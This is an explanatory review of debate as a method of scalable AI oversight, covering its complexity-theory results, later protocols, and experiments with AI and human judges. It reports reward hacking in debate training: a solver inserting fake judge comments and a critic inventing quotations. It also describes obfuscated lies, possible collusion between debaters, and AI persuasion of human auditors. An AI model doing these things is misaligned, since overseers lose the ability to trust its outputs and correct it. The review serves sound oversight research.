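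An example with numbers shows how much work this can save. Alice claims that the 1,024 lines of a company's accounts add up to £500,000. The real total is £499,900, because she has overstated one line by £100. The judge has no time to add up all the lines, so Alice must give a total for each half, and she says £250,000 for both. Her figures have to add up to £500,000, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob has done the sums and points to the second half, which really comes to £249,900. Alice splits those 512 lines into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and Bob again points to the wrong one. Ten halvings leave a single line:

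$$1024 \to 512 \to 256 \to 128 \to 64 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$

Alice says this line is £600. The judge looks at the invoice, sees £500 and declares Bob the winner, having done ten additions and checked one line. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number. Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a hundred halvings are enough for the numbers up to $2^{100}$.

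### The PSPACE result

To turn this into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$, which reads a question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. "Fast" means that $H$ runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer questions in P. It can also answer questions in NP if an AI system supplies a solution to check.

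Debate goes further. If each debater makes one statement, Alice wins when she can find a statement $x_0$ that convinces the judge whatever reply $x_1$ Bob gives. With more statements, this becomes

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

which means that Alice has an opening such that, for every reply by Bob, she has an answer, and so on until the judge sides with her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is probably much larger. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one example.

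The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the accounts example, Bob must know which half is wrong every time, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE that could take an astronomical amount of computation. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, training with a weak judge need not be limited to questions the judge could answer or check alone.

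Under the same idealised assumptions, the judge needs very little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads the name of that step and the three values involved. For a computation of $s$ steps, this takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 for about a million.

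### Lying must be harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues base their whole approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Arithmetic makes this true in the accounts example, because Alice cannot give correct figures for both halves without contradicting her total. In a debate about a contract or a research plan, whether the claim holds depends on the judge, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle the question for a given setting. If it does hold, they hope that both debaters will be honest at every *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own.

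Human judges may not meet the condition. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a true refutation may not persuade them. They may also remain impressed by a liar's emotional point after the opponent has shown that another of the liar's points was misleading. Under the rules, a debater should lose after one exposed flaw, but people used to ordinary arguments may find this unnatural.

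The judge may also not know the concepts in dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice names the first lemma she considers false, and the debate narrows to whether one statement about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors" follows from three others. A judge who knows neither term might still see from its form that the inference is valid. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, since a debater might make a statement that only looks logical.

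Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one piece does not refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

When a question is too hard to settle, a judge should reward a debater for admitting this and defending the admission. But if debaters can always win by saying a question is too hard, debate becomes useless.

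### Must the debaters already be honest?

Debate may seem circular, because if it works only when at least one debater tells the truth, developers would need an aligned AI system before they could train one. Debate also rewards AI systems for convincing people, which sounds like training them to deceive.

The rules of debate are supposed to make honesty the best way to win, so neither debater has to value honesty. If Alice lies, Bob earns the reward by exposing her, whatever he might otherwise prefer. The debaters also choose what to defend, so neither has to lie. In experiments, researchers often assign one debater a false answer, but only to test whether honesty wins.

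Making debate less adversarial can make it less safe. If developers rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, the two could agree on a falsehood and both be rewarded. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations instead. A debater could then easily discover its opponent's deliberate lies, though it might still struggle to prove them to the judge.

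This answers the objection as far as the training reward goes, provided the reward stays zero-sum. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable debater might hack the system so that both sides win forever. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt, if training has made it pursue winning. The reply does not cover two copies of a system that had already acquired some other goal, because both might prefer that goal to winning a debate.

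### Lies that change along the way

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided what they meant only after seeing where the argument was going. Suppose Alice's accounts add up only if "sales" includes tax in one half and excludes it in the other. A debate examines only one half, so she never has to use both meanings in front of the judge.

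The proposed remedy is *cross-examination*. When Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her at that moment. Bob can question the copy later, and it does not know which branch the debate has followed. If its answers contradict what Alice says now, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. If they agree, Alice has committed herself to one version of her argument, and Bob can point out the flaw in it. The 2018 digit experiment had already suggested that such a commitment puts a dishonest debater at a disadvantage.

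With cross-examination, debate can settle problems in NEXP, not just PSPACE. NEXP problems are those whose answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time, and these proofs may be far too long for a judge to read. The judge still sees only a small piece, but Alice now has to answer every question from one fixed proof. Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

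### One false claim among a hundred

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by dividing it into 100 sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Only one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows from other evidence that the main claim is false, but he has to choose one sub-claim to contest, and his chance of choosing the false one is 1 in 100. If Alice divides the chosen sub-claim into another 100 in the same way, his chance of reaching the error falls to 1 in 10,000. Training on the results would reward Alice for lying in almost every debate.

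The judge cannot simply side with Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same thing if the claim and all 100 sub-claims were true. Checking a few sub-claims would probably not tell the judge whether Bob is right, since 99 of the 100 are correct even when there is a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A liar can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could do that could also factor the number. In this example the judge might learn to distrust the liar, because finding factors is so much harder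 than running the test. With the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

They also describe a method of obfuscation. The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

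Honest arguments were also fragile. Two of them had around 30 parts each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust only conclusions that an honest debater could verify with that power. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from NEXP to MA, roughly the problems where one party can write out a proof and a fast checker, using some random choices, can verify it. Debaters with enough computing power to do this could write out their arguments in full and let an AI checker look for flaws. Obfuscation therefore threatens the main advantage of the branching game, that nobody has to write out the whole argument.

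### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave up that advantage for a stronger guarantee. Alice must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so Bob can look for a faulty step without having to guess which part of an unwritten argument contains the mistake. The guarantee is that the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

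"Doubly-efficient" means that both the debaters and the judge need limited resources. If an argument takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ units of memory, the debaters need to do about $T \log T$ work and the judge about $S \log T$. The judge consults a human only a fixed number of times, however large $T$ is. For a long legal contract, the human would see the same small number of sentences as for a short one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose this example because a misplaced comma in a law or contract can cost millions.

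They also allowed for people who sometimes answer the same question differently. Randomness had been a weakness of the 2018 game. A liar simulating a chaotic process could choose each chance event so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely. They formalised their main theorem on random judgements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The argument can take a lot of work to write. An AI system that writes code would have to document every piece thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible in practice because an argument people can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when its own reasoning is short. Similarly, an expert may reach a sound conclusion by intuition in a moment but need hundreds of pages to justify it to a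 layperson.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to dividing questions but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and divides it into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. If he does not know where an error lies, he can express that uncertainty in his probabilities. A debate proceeds as follows:

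1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction in which Bob's earlier estimate was off.
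5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the next question. They repeat the process from step 2 until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$, and Alice's reward in each is

$$R_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(v_k - \hat p_k).$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability for the current claim. The number $a_k$ is 1 if Alice says the probability is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value $v_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Bob's own estimates for the sub-claims determine $v_k$ in every round except the last, when a person judges the claim. Bob's reward is $-R_k$. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.2 in the last round and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.8 if the person judges the claim true and loses 0.2 if not.

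The number $\rho$ makes the stakes larger in each round than in the one before, so if Bob is caught late in the debate, he loses more than he gained by lying earlier. Alice also gets a small initial reward of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if her answer matches a yes or no drawn at random using Bob's first probability.

These rules change the outcome when one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. His estimates then imply that the main claim is false, as he maintains, while giving each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, but Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.01, so she gains very little. She also misses the initial reward, which she would have earned by admitting that the main claim was false.

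### The price of stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates when all 100 sub-claims are true. In a debate with $\rho = 4$ and one division into sub-claims, Alice would receive a reward of $1/4^2 = 0.0625$ against an honest Bob. If Bob denies her true claim, she loses that reward and can show only that his estimate for one sub-claim is off by 0.01. Bob therefore gains by lying, and the protocol fails to reward a correct argument.

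Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called *$\rho$-stability*. It requires that if each sub-claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the main conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument that needs all 100 sub-claims has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can overturn it. A claim that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

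Their theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable way of dividing the question, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob. And for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size can hold her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Alice's best reward therefore falls as she gives more wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from this that, if the assumptions hold for nearly all questions, she answers almost all of them correctly at equilibrium.

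The second part of the theorem holds even when an argument is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. Wrongly rejecting a claim is safer than wrongly accepting one, but it makes the method less useful. Mathematical proofs typically depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for less precise evidence.

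The original definition of stability was wrong, which invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

Even the corrected theorem has practical limits. The size of Bob's strategy grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten. Bob can handle the simple case above with one obvious estimate, but the general guarantee is realistic only if Alice divides each question into very few sub-claims. The guarantee also holds on average across questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to deal with systematic human errors and with information that debaters might hide in their sub-claims, and they say that a safety case based on debate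 has many other gaps.

### New protocols and a limit in 2026

The researchers who corrected the theorem also worked with Brown-Cohen on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

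Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a topic support her claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these if he checks a paper at random from her 66, and ten independent picks would expose her about 95% of the time. If she says that exactly 50 papers support her, one error could overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules allow him to reject the argument as too sensitive.

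Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy* under these rules, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does, whereas Bob's strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on Alice's. The new guarantee also applies to each individual question. When Alice is wrong, a single debate exposes her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debaters divide the question, so repeating the debate enough times makes detection very likely.

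Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. For an argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims, any such protocol needs at least 90 human judgements to be right 95% of the time. If each of those sub-claims depends on 100 more, the minimum is 9,000. A new debate protocol can get below this minimum only if it drops one of the proof's assumptions. They suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's own ability to solve the problem or some known structure in human judgement.

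*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, so a single AI system has to prove its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues say the method works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers follow a particular algebraic pattern. The first condition is close to stability, so arguments in which one error changes the conclusion are still difficult, whether there is one AI system or two.

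### Will training find the honest strategy?

All these theorems are about whether strategies exist, but developers have to find those strategies by training neural networks. Even if the right answer provably has a winning defence, a model may not learn to give it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of scalable oversight should therefore put learning at their centre.

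The gap between proving that a good Bob exists and training one is especially clear in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he exists by building him with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. But each correction requires the true answers, and finding those would take an exponential amount of computation. They say that the procedure "cannot be run". Real training would have to find a comparable Bob from the debate rewards alone.

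Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how both debaters might become honest and then, with no lies to refute, lose the ability to refute them. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool of opponents, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play. They also had no solid argument that debaters close to optimal play would be mostly honest, which matters because no trained system will play perfectly.

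Theory offers some guidance for training. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy has to respond to Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice then learns from an opponent who has had time to find the flaws in her strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under their own rules, because neither debater's best strategy depends on the other's.

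Developers could also check Alice's average reward. According to the theorem, if she cannot find stable arguments she can defend, a well-trained Bob will keep her reward below a known threshold. A high reward is therefore a sign of success only if Bob is strong enough, since a weak Bob would let Alice earn it by lying.

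## Do debate and AI assistance make weaker judges more accurate?

Researchers usually test debate by giving a judge questions with known answers and measuring how often the judge answers correctly. They compare this with the judge's accuracy under two simpler methods. In *direct answering*, the judge answers without help. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Judges have usually been more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate has beaten direct answering much less reliably. The comparison with direct answering matters more, because a judge who does as well alone gains nothing from the debaters.

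Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 50% of the questions, the same as guessing between two answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) use consultancy to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

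### Debates about a hidden text

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long texts. The debaters could read the text, and the judge had to rely on what they quoted from it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues tried again in 2023 with better debaters, hiring half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

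In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results on the same texts with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Shah and colleagues also cite Arnesen's 2024 study, in which training models to win debates against copies of themselves raised judge accuracy by about 4%. But Rein tried debate on coding in 2024 and got mostly negative results.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the benefit went beyond finding the right quotation. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth set added images, which the judge and debaters could all see.

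Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. Each debate lasted three rounds. For each turn, the debater wrote four arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text questions |
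|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the two middle judges are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to make use of a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the two middle judges little or not at all when nothing was hidden from them.

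Debate can easily help a judge that hasn't read the text a question is about. If the question is what a character keeps in the attic, the judge can only guess, and one quotation may settle the matter, especially as a tool confirmed that each quotation came from the text. If the question is a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information. The debaters can add only reasoning, and one of them is defending a wrong answer. To benefit, the judge has to tell sound reasoning from unsound, which is close to the skill it lacked in the first place. Even on questions about a text, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

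Another possible cause is that developers tune and test models mostly on plain questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Kenton and colleagues noticed that asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict either didn't change its accuracy or lowered it. They suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning over the better reasoning in the debate.

Judges were as accurate after one round of debate as after three. Picking the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without making judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues count both results as mildly negative for debate as a training method, since training would also make debaters more persuasive.

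### What happens when the AI chooses its side?

In real use, an AI system gives the answer it prefers, so assigning it the wrong answer half the time is artificial. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where the consultant was assigned the answer the model would have given anyway. For debate, they treated the debater with the model's preferred answer as the one that had chosen its answer. They call these *open* consultancy and *open* debate.

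The model chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always agreed with it would therefore score 84% on the other text questions without catching any errors. Open consultancy has roughly this problem. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes.

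Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. On hidden texts, their overall accuracy was lower. Open debate may still be worthwhile for training, because training rewards the errors that a judge misses.

Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strength. All five were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, as debate requires. But on questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters got stronger, and the judges became only slightly more accurate.

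### When can a critic help a judge who sees everything?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains from debate with nothing hidden from the judge, though only for some pairs of models. Their strong model proposes its own solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend an answer the researchers assigned. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic, so any difference comes from the critic.

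The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
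|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for the two smaller-gain pairs are not statistically significant.

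According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Being better at solving the problems is not enough. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, yet the judge gained nothing. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often after hearing from a critic, treating the criticism as testimony to be weighed.

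Where a critic did help, it mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of argument again brought no measurable improvement. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis, which developers could test before relying on a given critic and judge.

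*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results for AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one defending a falsehood. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy did not change significantly for three other commercial models. Judges that already answer most of these questions correctly have little room to improve, and debate can lead a weak judge to abandon correct answers.

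### Training on the judge's verdicts

In nearly all these experiments, researchers prompted existing models to debate without training them to do so. Google DeepMind wants to use debate to supply training rewards, and a model in training learns whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this use of debate on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces human raters.

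One player, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not learn. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes are yes, for example, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The comparison condition has no Bob. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement.

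Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps.

With Bob, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with a program that checked the answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

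$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The stability matters more than the two points because developers cannot tell when accuracy begins to fall on a task without an answer key. They need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

Debate did not make the players honest. In the early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge tended to believe, and he soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit the length of his criticisms, and tested limits of up to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge. The limits also have a drawback, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

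Even with a limit, Bob learned to quibble over the wording of problems. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the normal judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

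These players improved the training signal, although they did not argue the way debaters are supposed to in theory. In a related test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever that was. Bob got better at convincing this judge only slowly, even though the same model could quickly learn which solutions were correct.

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues blame this on the problems being easier, since the model could solve nearly all of them before training. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several arguments. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

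### People as judges

All of this concerns AI judges, which researchers use because they are cheap and fast. The 2025 plan ultimately relies on human judgement, so it matters whether people behave the same way. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and gave them the same debates as the AI judges, with at most 100 words per turn. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also be wrong about how the US government treated them in the 1970s.

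People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Because the two groups started from different levels, debate's advantage looks larger when judged by its sixteen-point gain than by final accuracy, where it leads by about nine points. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing. A developer who used such verdicts to reward a model would reward the wrong side in more than two out of five debates.

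Taking judges' confidence into account improved accuracy, but discussion after the debate did not. In a sample that combined people who judged a debate alone with people who also discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly. Among the 28% of the sample who said they were at least 85% confident, 75% chose correctly. Weighting votes by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

People also use AI help in ways its designers did not intend. *Human-AI Complementarity* measured this in fact-checking, a task Google DeepMind already needs people for. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and asked whether each was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

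It would be easy to conclude that people should leave the task to the AI. But the AI rater also produced a confidence score, based on how often it reached the same verdict when run up to 50 times. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from the share of sentences they took over:

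$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The researchers then tested whether AI assistance could improve people's judgement on those 280 sentences, where the AI was less accurate than they were. Different groups saw different parts of the AI rater's work. Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning and verdict, helped significantly. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

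This version helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, with raters reaching up to 86% accuracy on those sentences. When the AI was wrong, however, raters did significantly worse than people without any help, because they accepted its mistakes. The researchers call this over-reliance, and warning raters that the AI could be wrong did not prevent it. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

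Raters also saw a simple debate, with one AI case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This eliminated over-reliance on the AI, but the raters did no better than unaided ones, even when the AI's own verdict was correct. They may have ignored both cases. The debate was a single exchange with no replies, so it provides little evidence about longer debates, but a list of quotations helped these raters more.

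The combined method reached 91.3% when several people rated each sentence with the quotations to help them. In a later round, after raters from the same pool had had more practice, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, reaching 90.3%. A developer who chooses one form of assistance therefore has to keep testing it as the raters, and presumably the AI, get better.

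### Can people withstand a more persuasive AI?

Jan Leike and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people could judge debaters more persuasive than themselves. AI systems are now more persuasive than people, at least in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

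The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

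Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap in persuasiveness but did not close it. The AI normally answered almost at once, with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply.

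The study's participants heard only one side, as in consultancy, so it did not test debate. It also could not measure whether people became more or less accurate, because a policy question has no answer key. But it does show that an AI can easily get a human judge to agree with it. An overseer who talks to a single AI system is therefore vulnerable, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets.

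In a debate both sides have the same skill, so extra persuasiveness need not favour the liar. It is less clear that it favours honesty, because the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow with skill in the 2024 experiments when nothing was hidden from the judge. A length limit looks like a sensible precaution, because it removed the AI's advantage over expert humans here and stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in Google DeepMind's training experiment. But an AI limited to 50 words was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

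### How well can an experiment imitate superhuman AI?

Since nobody can yet run a debate between superhuman systems, researchers look for a trend as the gap between judge and debater widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure one with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the system it oversees has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

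$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. But a model's rating as an overseer can differ from its general ability, because overseeing may be easier than evading oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore had many models play both roles in four games and compared their ratings in each role with their general ratings on a public leaderboard.

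Debate had the best results of the setups tested. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters barely changed. But in a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, greater ability helped the model hiding the flaw more.

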